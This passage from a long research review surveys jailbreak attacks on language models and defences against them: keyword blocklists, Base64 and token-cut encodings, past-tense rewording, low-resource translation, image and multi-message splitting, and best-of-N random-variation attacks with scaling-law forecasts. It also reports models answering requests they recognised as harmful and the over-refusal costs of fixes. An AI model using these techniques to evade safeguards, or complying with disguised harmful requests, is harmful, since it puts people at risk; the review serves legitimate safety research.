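| Five patterns (Heimann and colleagues) | 22.2% | 0.29% of one set of contracts, none of another |
| 93 patterns with normalization and decoding (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş) | 61.05% | 6.05% |
| A looser set of rules (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş) | 83.53% | 52.66% |

The two studies used different attacks, so their figures do not show that 93 patterns are better than five. The contract test had nine attack templates, and a rate of 22.2% corresponds to catching two of them. Some templates used stock phrases for telling a model to disregard its instructions, while others worded much the same demand like a contract clause.

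The looser rules in the CASCADE study flagged more than half of the harmless texts, but the format of the test material explains most of these errors. The researchers had placed 747 of the harmless texts inside a fixed imitation of a software command, and the rules flagged all of them, apparently because of that wrapping. The rules flagged only 54 of the other 774, or 7%. All the CASCADE figures come from texts that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had available while developing the system, so it may do worse on new attacks.

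Even flagging 6.05% of harmless messages would be a problem in a popular service. Suppose one message in a thousand is malicious. Out of a million messages, the 93-pattern filter would catch about 610 of the 1,000 malicious ones and flag about 60,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of its alarms would be false.

In a smaller test, Niloy and Rahaman put a nine-pattern blocklist in front of two downloadable models. Successful attacks fell from 10 to 7 out of 20 on Mistral-7B and from 9 to 5 out of 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the answers with the same faulty list of refusal phrases, so these figures are provisional. The blocklist stopped none of ten harmless prompts, but ten is too few to rule out substantial overblocking. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless prompt in six would still let all ten through about 16% of the time.

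A trained classifier can also depend on particular phrases. Heimann and colleagues scored several hundred sentences with Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small model trained to detect prompt injection. The larger of its two versions gave the sentences an average score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they put one stock attack phrase in front of the same sentences, the average rose to about 0.94. Still, *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, concludes that model-based filters generalise better to new attacks than fixed rules do.

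Unusual characters can also trigger a chatbot's safeguards, as they did with spam filters. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) found that disguising the characters of a request worked slightly worse than asking plainly on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while indirect wording worked better.

### What lists are good for

Lists are fast and take little compute. The 93-pattern filter needed a median of 0.63 milliseconds per text on a laptop, while texts that CASCADE sent to a language model for review took a median of 2.2 seconds, about 3,500 times as long. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes keyword filters as computationally efficient but vulnerable to paraphrase, translation and encoding. A service can use a list to reject the easy cases and save slower checks for the rest.

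Many people copy published jailbreaks, and lists of forbidden text also work well against these copies. A developer can add the fixed part of a jailbreak to a list within minutes, without retraining the model. The list then blocks exact copies, and normalizing the input before checking it lets the list catch simple alterations too.

A correctly working list guarantees that no text containing a listed string gets past the check. This is useful when the string itself is the secret, such as a password that must never appear in an answer. But a developer who wants to block a forbidden request needs to stop every way of writing it, and the guarantee covers only the ways on the list.

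### Lists of permitted inputs

A developer can avoid this problem by listing what users may send and rejecting everything else. The quiz website could accept only "What is the capital of [country]?", with users choosing the country from a menu of the 193 member states of the United Nations. Someone could check all 193 questions and their answers in an afternoon. The program would reject a request rewritten with a new paraphrase, spelling or code.

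Glukhov and colleagues develop this idea for an e-mail assistant. Its designers would approve a set of templates, such as a request to schedule a meeting with certain people at a certain time. Users could still write freely if a language model then chose the template closest to their request. The model might choose the wrong template, either by mistake or because an attacker tricked it, but the result would still be an approved one.

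Some blanks in the templates, such as a menu of countries, are easy to check, but others, such as the subject line of an e-mail, can contain any text, including a forbidden request. Glukhov and colleagues therefore replace this free text with placeholders and store it separately, so that a model can handle the template without reading what the user entered. If a later step passes the stored text to a language model, the original problem returns.

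This design gives up most of what makes a chatbot useful. The quiz program could not explain why Paris became the capital, and it would reject "What's the capital of France?" unless someone had approved that wording or added a model to interpret it. Glukhov and colleagues note that with fixed inputs and deterministic answers, a developer could replace the language model with a lookup table, which would be "far less useful". The design suits a narrow tool with a few predictable tasks, but a general assistant has to accept requests that nobody has written down in advance.

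## Why does a model follow versions that its safety training misses?

A version of a forbidden request succeeds only if the model can follow it and doesn't refuse it. The abilities to follow and to refuse requests come from different stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns many languages, codes and spellings by predicting the next token across a huge collection of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that many jailbreaks exploit this difference by putting the request in a form that the model learned to read but not to refuse. They called the problem *mismatched generalization*, and much of the later research on jailbreaks starts from their account.

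Wei and colleagues also described *competing objectives*, in which a prompt brings the model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to be safe. For example, a prompt can tell the model never to apologise, which rules out most of the usual refusals. Such a prompt can leave the request itself unchanged, so mismatched generalization matters more for explaining how a model responds to different versions of a request.

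### Encoded requests

Base64 is a standard code for writing any data with 64 ordinary characters. Wei and colleagues encoded 32 forbidden requests in it, told three models to answer in the same code, and sorted the responses by hand. None of the models had answered more than 3% of these requests when they were written in plain English.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
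| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted this attack mainly because it couldn't read the encoded requests. GPT-4 could read them, and it answered a third and refused the rest, so its refusal training did work on some encoded text.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because each new ability gives attackers another way to write a request. They argued for *safety-capability parity*, meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their evidence is indirect because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes their account as a prominent hypothesis.

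Goldstein and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Only the two larger models could answer the encoded France question.

The researchers also gave each model 50 safe and 50 harmful prompts, both in plain English and encoded. The larger models, which do better on standard benchmarks, were less safe on the encoded harmful prompts. This is partly because a model that can't decode a request can't give a harmful answer to it, which is also why GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted Base64. The sample was only three models from one family, but other models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could handle the encoded questions, but the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku could not. When Goldstein and colleagues tried encoded conversations on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May 2023, they got harmless, irrelevant replies. By late 2024, the method worked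 on most leading models.

A model can reply to an encoded message without fully understanding it. When Goldstein and colleagues asked in an encoded message what year the Second World War ended, the largest Llama model replied, "Yes, the World War 2 ended in 1945." In several of their published jailbreaks, the model also gives a short reply beginning with "Yes", this time to an offensive question. If encoding makes a model more likely to say yes to anything, these replies are weaker evidence of a gap in refusals than a detailed forbidden answer would be.

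### Unusual token cuts

Geh and colleagues tested how well models understand non-canonical tokenizations. They measured a tokenization's distance from the canonical one as the number of token insertions needed to produce it. Turning [p, enguin] into [peng, uin] requires inserting two tokens, so the distance between them is 2.

The researchers wrote 15 multiple-choice questions and sampled 128 tokenizations at each distance. The accuracy of small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 fell smoothly as the distance grew, and a few unfamiliar cuts lowered it only slightly.

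Models tended to comply more with a forbidden request as its tokenization moved further from the canonical one. Geh and colleagues took one request for malicious software, sampled 16 tokenizations at each distance and generated 32 answers to each. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an automated test that gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a relevant, specific answer. The canonical tokenization usually scored lowest. Llama 3's score rose with distance and then fell, perhaps because the model was becoming less able to interpret the request.

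OLMo 2's score mostly kept rising. Geh and colleagues suggest that this model retains meaning better, but it did poorly on random tokenizations in tests by Zheng and colleagues, which makes that explanation less certain.

Geh and colleagues then used a search program to choose a tokenization for each request in three larger test sets. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score with the canonical tokenization, then with the chosen one.

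| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

All nine scores rose, but some only slightly. The method was weakest on Gemma 2, where it scored 0.104 on the Malicious set, compared with 0.336 for AutoDAN, an attack that adds text before and after the request. On OLMo 2, an attack with fixed templates did better than this method on all three sets. Combining methods sometimes lowered the score. Adding the researchers' tokenizations to AutoDAN, for example, lowered its score for Gemma 2 on AdvBench from 0.429 to 0.390.

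These results complicate the account of Wei and colleagues. Pretraining and refusal training both use canonical tokenizations, so neither directly teaches a model to read [peng, uin]. Geh and colleagues suggest that pretraining is extensive enough for a model to learn to understand a text's other tokenizations, while refusal training is too small for refusals to generalise as far. If they are right, the gap depends both on which texts each kind of training contains and on how far that training generalises.

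### Past tense

Rewording a request in ordinary English can expose the same gap. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 forbidden requests as questions about the past. In a harmless case, "How do I bake sourdough bread?" would become "How did people bake sourdough bread?".

Putting a request in the past tense can change its meaning. "What is the capital of Germany?" has one answer, Berlin, but the answer to "What was the capital of Germany?" could also be Bonn. When a request asks for instructions, the difference often matters little, because a method that worked a few years ago usually still works.

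The researchers tried up to 20 rewrites of each request and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. They also repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |

Repeated tries explain only part of the result for GPT-4o, since a single past-tense rewrite succeeded for 57% of the requests. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rate after 20 tries was 65% instead of 88%.

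By that stricter judge, an older attack that adds a computer-generated string to the request succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewriting also succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o.

For most models, the past tense worked on nearly every request about hacking or fraud, but less often on requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on the last three topics contain conspicuous words that often trigger a refusal by themselves.

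To test whether extra training would help, they then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, and tested it on the other 50. They also measured *over-refusal*, the rejection of harmless requests, on 100 borderline but harmless prompts.

| Share of refusals in the extra training | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
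| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The refusals carried over to requests outside the training examples, so a few hundred examples can protect against far more texts than the same number of blocklist entries. However, someone first has to notice that the past tense is a problem. The stronger fixes also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts.

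### Translation

Refusals carry over to some languages much better than to others. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 forbidden requests into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 and translated its responses back into English. Four of the languages were *low-resource*, meaning that little training text is available in them. The table shows these four and three others.

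| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Ukrainian | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

An attacker who tried all four low-resource languages would have succeeded on 79% of the requests.

In Hmong and Guarani, GPT-4 often named the language or translated the text into English instead of responding to the request. If we leave out the unclear responses, it answered 76% of the remaining requests in Zulu and 86% in Hmong. GPT-4 seems to have understood only about a third of the Hmong requests, but it refused very few of the ones it understood.

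Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite evidence that refusal training in English generalises to other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same concept similarly in different languages but needs distinct representations for different tenses. This explanation fits the results for Italian and Ukrainian better than those for Zulu and Hmong. A model is trained on so little text in a low-resource language that it may not connect that language to English closely enough for refusals to carry over.

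Translation alone now seems much less effective. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on 47 forbidden requests in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Its Zulu rate is far below the 53% that Yong and colleagues found, though they used different requests.

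Jailbreaks spread over several messages still worked. Marx and Dunaiski sent the seven models the user messages from 55 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model. Success rates across models ranged from 52.7% to 83.6% in English and from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans. Since the attack worked about as well in English, translation can't be the main reason for its success.

Success rates were lower in Zulu and Xhosa, where the models also gave more irrelevant or garbled replies. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to poor machine translation, noting that native speakers raised the rates by about 12 percentage points in each language. But these speakers also adapted their messages to the model's replies. People who adapted their messages in English gained 15 points without any translation, so better wording in Zulu and Xhosa may have contributed little.

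### The same content in another structure

A user can also split a request across several messages or send it as a picture of the words. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) defines safety under such changes. The definition uses a rule that pairs each input with another of the same meaning, such as an English text with its Welsh translation. A system is safe under that rule if, whenever it responds safely to one input in a pair, it also responds safely to the other.

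Their tests covered models released up to 2024. The table shows success rates for some of these models, with the images containing English text.

| Model | English text | Welsh text | Tamil text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 6% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 24% | 8% | 13% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 30% |
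| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 26% |

The most dangerous format differed between models. Broomfield and colleagues credit the Gemini models with exceptionally strong defences against translated text. But they also score a response 0 when the model fails to understand the request, and across models, only 45% of the written instructions in low-resource languages were understood properly. The Gemini models may therefore have scored some of their zeros by misunderstanding requests rather than refusing them.

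Two formats can also have similar average success rates even when different attacks succeed in each. Text attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% when split across several. For Claude 3 Opus, though, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that testers report how consistently a model responds to equivalent versions, along with its score on the standard wording.

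Another experiment by Broomfield and colleagues gives unusually direct support to the mismatch account. They had GPT-4o restate the request in each image as a plain English instruction, then checked whether it refused that text. If it did, the system rejected the original. This reduced the success rate of two strong image attacks from 44% to 6%. GPT-4o could usually work out the request in an image and would refuse it in plain English, but often failed to refuse it as an image.

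### Recognising harm without refusing

A rival explanation is that models sometimes recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found signs of this in OpenAI's o1 models, which produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. When attacks succeeded by putting the request in the past tense, the summary of this reasoning included a statement that the request might be harmful. The model then often answered because the question was about history.

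*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies two patterns of activations in downloadable models, one that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model refuses. For some jailbreaks, the harm pattern stayed strong while the refusal pattern weakened. In the model Qwen2, a detector based on the harm pattern was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the guard classifier Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between harm and refusal in five model families.

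For other disguises, the harmful meaning may form too late to trigger a refusal. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that repeatedly use one word in place of another. A harmless example would call Paris "the teapot" for several sentences and then ask for directions to the teapot. In Llama 3 8B, the substitute word keeps its usual meaning in the early layers and takes on the other meaning in later ones. Layer 12 of 32 has the most influence on refusal, and it comes before this change.

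Yona and colleagues therefore suspect that the model checks for harm before the harmful meaning has formed. They also consider the possibility that the word carries a mixture of both meanings, which is enough to produce a harmful answer but too weak to trigger a refusal.

Other researchers put more weight on how shallow refusal training is. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, conclude from experiments that indirect wording gets past safety training because the training often teaches models to refuse without reasoning deeply about the request. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that ordinary refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts. Training models to reason about safety guidelines helped them use knowledge they already had and resist unfamiliar attacks.

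These findings fit together if refusal training mostly ties refusals to familiar features of a request. A model could then have enough information to recognise an unfamiliar version as harmful but fail to use that information to refuse. The request would still get through because its form is unfamiliar, so this explanation would refine Wei and colleagues' account rather than overturn it.

If a model already represents a request as harmful internally, training that links refusal to that representation, as *HARC* proposes, could cover many versions of the request at once. Such training would help less if the representation never forms or forms too late.

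### What newer models have closed

Developers have closed some of the simplest gaps. When Yong and colleagues tried Base64 on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it worked on only 0.19% of their requests. They suspect that OpenAI had added protection against it.

Reasoning offers a more general remedy, because a model can decode a request before it decides whether to answer. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how OpenAI taught its o-series models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about these rules. In one example, o1 decodes a forbidden request written in ROT13, recognises the attempt to trick it and refuses. GPT-4 had given unclear responses to 62% of the ROT13 requests from Wei and colleagues. Greater ability can therefore help a model refuse a version as well as follow it. OpenAI reports that this training generalises strongly to unfamiliar safety problems.

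Outside researchers got less encouraging results. Past-tense rewriting succeeded on 78% of requests with o1-preview and 84% with o1-mini, although many of the answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker. OpenAI's input filter blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. Goldstein and colleagues found that the full o1 model often blocked encoded conversations, but they could get past its defences by continuing the conversation for longer.

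Models from 2025 resist some disguises better, such as the altered characters that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested, but indirect wording still helped attackers. Progress also varies between developers. In 2026, for example, FAR.AI succeeded in using an old public jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A model that resists each technique separately may still be vulnerable to a combination of them. On Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues tested Base64, an instruction to avoid the usual refusal phrases, and an instruction to begin with an agreeable sentence. Separately, these succeeded on 38%, 16% and 0% of requests, but together on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes such results to mismatched generalization. Its hypothesis is that a combination takes the model further from its safety training than any single technique does.

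## How does an attacker's success grow with the number of versions tried?

An attacker who doesn't know which version of a request will work can try many of them. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened on the others. A single try then fails with probability 1 − p, and N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

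If p is 0.01, the attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 tries. If p is 0.0001, reaching 63% takes 10,000 tries. As a rule of thumb, 1/p tries give a chance of about 63%, and three times as many give about 95%.

### Easy and hard requests

An attack success rate is an average over many requests, and p differs between them. Suppose p is 0.01 for half of the requests in a test and 0.0001 for the other half. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker has succeeded on 63% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, an average of 32%. After 10,000 tries, the attacker has succeeded on 100% and 63%, an average of 82%. The table compares this mixture with a test in which every request has the same average rate, 0.00505.

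| Tries per request | All requests equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 40% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% |

Up to ten tries, the two columns are almost identical. After that, the easy requests have already succeeded, and further progress depends on the hard ones. For a given average rate, differences between requests can only lower the curve. They also make it hard to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries from the rate after one.

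Tests of real models show the same flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections against Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%.

### The original best-of-N experiment

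A *best-of-N* attack makes up to N tries at one request and succeeds if any of them works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a version that randomly shuffled letters inside words, switched capitals and altered a few characters for each try. The France question might become "WhAt is the cPatIal of FnaRce?".

The researchers took 159 forbidden requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and sent up to 10,000 versions of each to eight models. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers read every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

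Reading the flagged answers was important because a judge's errors accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then over 10,000 tries it will almost certainly flag at least one, and a request the model never answered will count as a success.

Hughes and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 159 requests, once each in plain English, and it gave a forbidden answer to one of them (0.6%). When they made random changes to the requests, the rate rose to 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o's rate was 50% after 100 tries, which cost $9, and 89% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate rose from 0% on one plain try to 50% after 10,000 tries with random changes.

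More than half of the eventual successes came within the first 100 tries on the Claude and GPT models, but only 22 to 30% did on the Gemini models. The attack also worked with pictures of text and with recorded speech, though pictures were less effective than typed text. On GPT-4o, for example, after 7,200 tries the attack had succeeded on 56% of requests with pictures and 87% with typed text.

### Changing the text or repeating it

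Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so repeating a request unchanged can also succeed, as Chouldechova and colleagues found. The random changes might therefore have added little to the attack's success.

Hughes and colleagues compared sending each request unchanged 500 times with sending 500 randomly changed versions of it. On three leading models, the changed versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, they succeeded on 24% of requests, which implies about 7% for the unchanged ones.

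Setting the randomness of the model's token choices to the minimum lowered the attack's success rate after 10,000 tries by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack therefore got much of its variation from the changed text, although chance in the model's answers also helped.

Most of the successful versions were unreliable. When sent again, they produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time across text, pictures and audio. For text alone the figure was about 30%, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version that works 20% of the time is still useful to an attacker, who has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five more tries. The researchers found no clear pattern distinguishing the successful versions from the failures.

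The difficulty of a request was more stable across models. Requests that needed many tries on one model usually needed many on others. The rank correlations between most pairs of models were 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean exactly the same order of difficulty. This supports treating p as partly a property of the request.

An attacker with a limited number of tries must also decide how often to repeat each version. Suppose half of the versions of a request always work and half never do. Sending one random version twice succeeds 50% of the time, while sending a new random version each time succeeds 75% of the time. Biroli (2026) showed mathematically in *Escaping Alignment* that using a new random version for every try is always at least as good as repeating one.

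Trying the same version repeatedly can still save computing power, because a model that has already processed a text needs less computation to generate further answers to it. In Biroli's calculation for a small Qwen model, the attack that used the least computing power made about four tries per version if processing a new text took as much computation as generating one answer.

### Fitting a curve

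Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted most of their results:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b).

Here ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of tries, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. As the success rate approaches 100%, −log(ASR) approaches zero, and b determines how quickly this happens as N grows. The formula is a *power law*, so each tenfold increase in tries multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor.

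The two success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, give a rough estimate of b. With natural logarithms, −log(0.41) is 0.89 and −log(0.78) is 0.25. That drop came with a hundredfold increase in tries, so b is about 0.28, and each tenfold increase multiplies −log(success rate) by about 0.53. If the pattern continued, the attack would succeed on 88% of requests after 100,000 tries and 93% after a million.

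The researchers tested such forecasts by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 tries and using it to predict the final success rate. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text and 4.6 across text, pictures and audio. But the forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the attack might eventually succeed on any request. The formula can't show this because its success rate approaches 100% whenever b is positive. A model could refuse some requests every time and still produce a similar curve over the first 10,000 tries.

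### Three accounts of the growth

In 2026, three groups of researchers tried to explain the shape of the curve by how p varies between requests. They agree that the hardest requests determine how the attacker's success grows after many tries, but they make different assumptions about how hard those requests are.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that the rates follow a *Beta distribution*. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a shape set by two numbers, α and β. After N tries, the requests that have not yet yielded mostly have rates below about 1/N. In a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a rate below some small value x is proportional to x^α. Replacing x with 1/N gives

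share of requests that have not yielded ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. If α is 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in tries halves this share. A smaller α means that more requests have rates near zero, so success grows more slowly. When most requests have yielded, the formula is nearly the same as the one Hughes and colleagues found by fitting curves.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000 tries, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple method that calculates the chance of success in N tries as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the request's observed success rate. If a request has no successes in 100 tries, the simple method sets p to zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, even though a request with a true success rate of 1%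 has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

In one of the twelve tests, random text changes succeeded on 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 tries. The simple method had predicted 77.2%, and Feng and colleagues had predicted 89.4%. On the first try, the random changes did worse than ADV-LLM, an attack that adds a string written by a specially trained model. By the fifteenth try they had overtaken ADV-LLM, which reached only 75.2% after 1,000, so a comparison based on one try would not have shown which attack works better for someone who can make fifteen.

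Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argued that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. If the model is almost perfectly safe on some requests, a few of them survive even a very large number of tries, and failures decline as a power law. But a strong attack may leave some risk on every request. If every request yields with a probability of at least 0.001 per try, no more than 0.0045% can survive 10,000 tries on average. The share of failures then has the form

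C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The first factor containing N is a power law. The second is exponential and eventually makes the share fall much faster. The number μ is zero if some requests are almost perfectly safe and positive if even the safest request carries some risk.

In experiments by Halder and colleagues, adding an adversarial string to the requests made the attacker's failures on Llama 3.2 3B decline faster than a power law with more attempts. On a stronger OpenAI model, the decline stayed close to a power law even under attack, presumably because the model remained almost perfectly safe on some requests.

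Biroli disputes both the fixed exponent and the change to exponential growth, arguing instead that the rates are roughly *log-normal*, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Extremely low rates are then rarer than in a Beta distribution. The exponent would then rise gradually, so each tenfold increase in tries would remove a larger share of the remaining failures than the last. This could explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the most vulnerable models.

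On Qwen2.5-7B, a downloadable model, Biroli measured an exponent of 0.33 at 30 tries, 0.49 at 100 and 0.89 at 3,000, whereas the exponent of a true power law is constant.

Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the small size of test sets. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest of 400 requests, the average failure rate after N versions is (1 − p)^N / 400, where p is the success rate per version on the hardest request. This falls exponentially with N. The decline would then reflect the size of the test set, even if the model would be safer still on requests outside it. When Biroli selected random subsets of the 400 requests, larger subsets followed the log-normal curve for longer before the exponential decline began.

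This experiment shows that a small test set can produce an exponential decline, but not that it caused the one Halder and colleagues observed. They used a different kind of attack, which optimizes the added text, and Biroli's model does not cover such attacks. Both explanations could be correct in different cases. Researchers could distinguish them by repeating Halder and colleagues' attack with a much larger set of requests and checking whether the exponential decline starts later.

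Biroli's evidence has other limits. The five models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests added random noise to the vectors inside the model, which a chatbot user can't do, although random character changes gave a similar pattern on one model. Biroli did not test paraphrases. The main judge was also unreliable. Only 14% of the flagged answers that Biroli checked by hand were harmful. A stricter judge was correct for 79% of the answers it flagged, and the exponent also rose when its labels were used.

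### How much the choice of curve matters

Biroli fitted the competing curves to results from up to 100 augmentations per request and forecast the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000. On average, the log-normal forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.2 on both main models, and the Beta forecasts by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9. For one of the models, the two kinds of forecast were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to 1,000 tries, so their good results don't show which curve is right beyond that.

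*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method of Feng and colleagues to an attack that combines several techniques, with 100 tries per request. The attack succeeded on nearly every try for some requests, rarely for many others, and never for a large share. A single Beta distribution could not represent this pattern, so the study added a group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero. If such a group exists, the overall success rate will stay below 100% however many tries the attacker makes.

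The next table uses invented figures to show how far the forecasts can differ. In each row, the attack succeeds on half of the requests within 100 tries.

| Assumption about the remaining failures | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fall as N^(−0.3) | 75% | 87% | 94% |
| The exponent starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in tries | 81% | 96% | 99.5% |
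| They fall as N^(−0.3) × e^(−0.0005N) | 84% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| A fifth of all requests never yield, and the other failures fall as N^(−0.3) | 65% | 72% | 76% |

At 1,000 tries, the first three rows are within nine percentage points of each other. At 10,000, 13% of requests are still safe in the first row and 0.1% in the third. If the second or third row were correct, a developer who assumed a fixed exponent would greatly overestimate how many requests stay safe from a persistent attacker. If the fourth row were correct, the same assumption would make the model look less safe than it is.

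100 tries may not be enough to tell which row applies. At that point, the exponential factor in the third row changes the result by only about 5%, which a test of a few hundred requests could easily miss. A developer worried about attackers with 10,000 tries therefore needs to try thousands of versions of at least some requests.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* relates success to the attacker's computing power instead of the number of tries, and proposes a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Measuring computing power makes it easier to compare attacks that use different amounts of it per try.

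These curves are all averages over a set of requests. Someone who wants the answer to one request needs to know p for that request, and the average is little guide to it. The number of tries an attacker gets also depends on the service, since account monitoring may stop them long before the ten-thousandth.

### Rare answers and paraphrases

Random character changes produce only a small fraction of the ways to write a request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied both plain repetition and rewording. They first sent 313 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT test to five downloadable models without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer when the model gave only its most predictable answer and when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers.

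| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model that appears to refuse nearly everything may therefore still give harmful answers to many requests on rare attempts. An automated judge scored these answers, so some of the increase may come from its errors accumulating, as described above.

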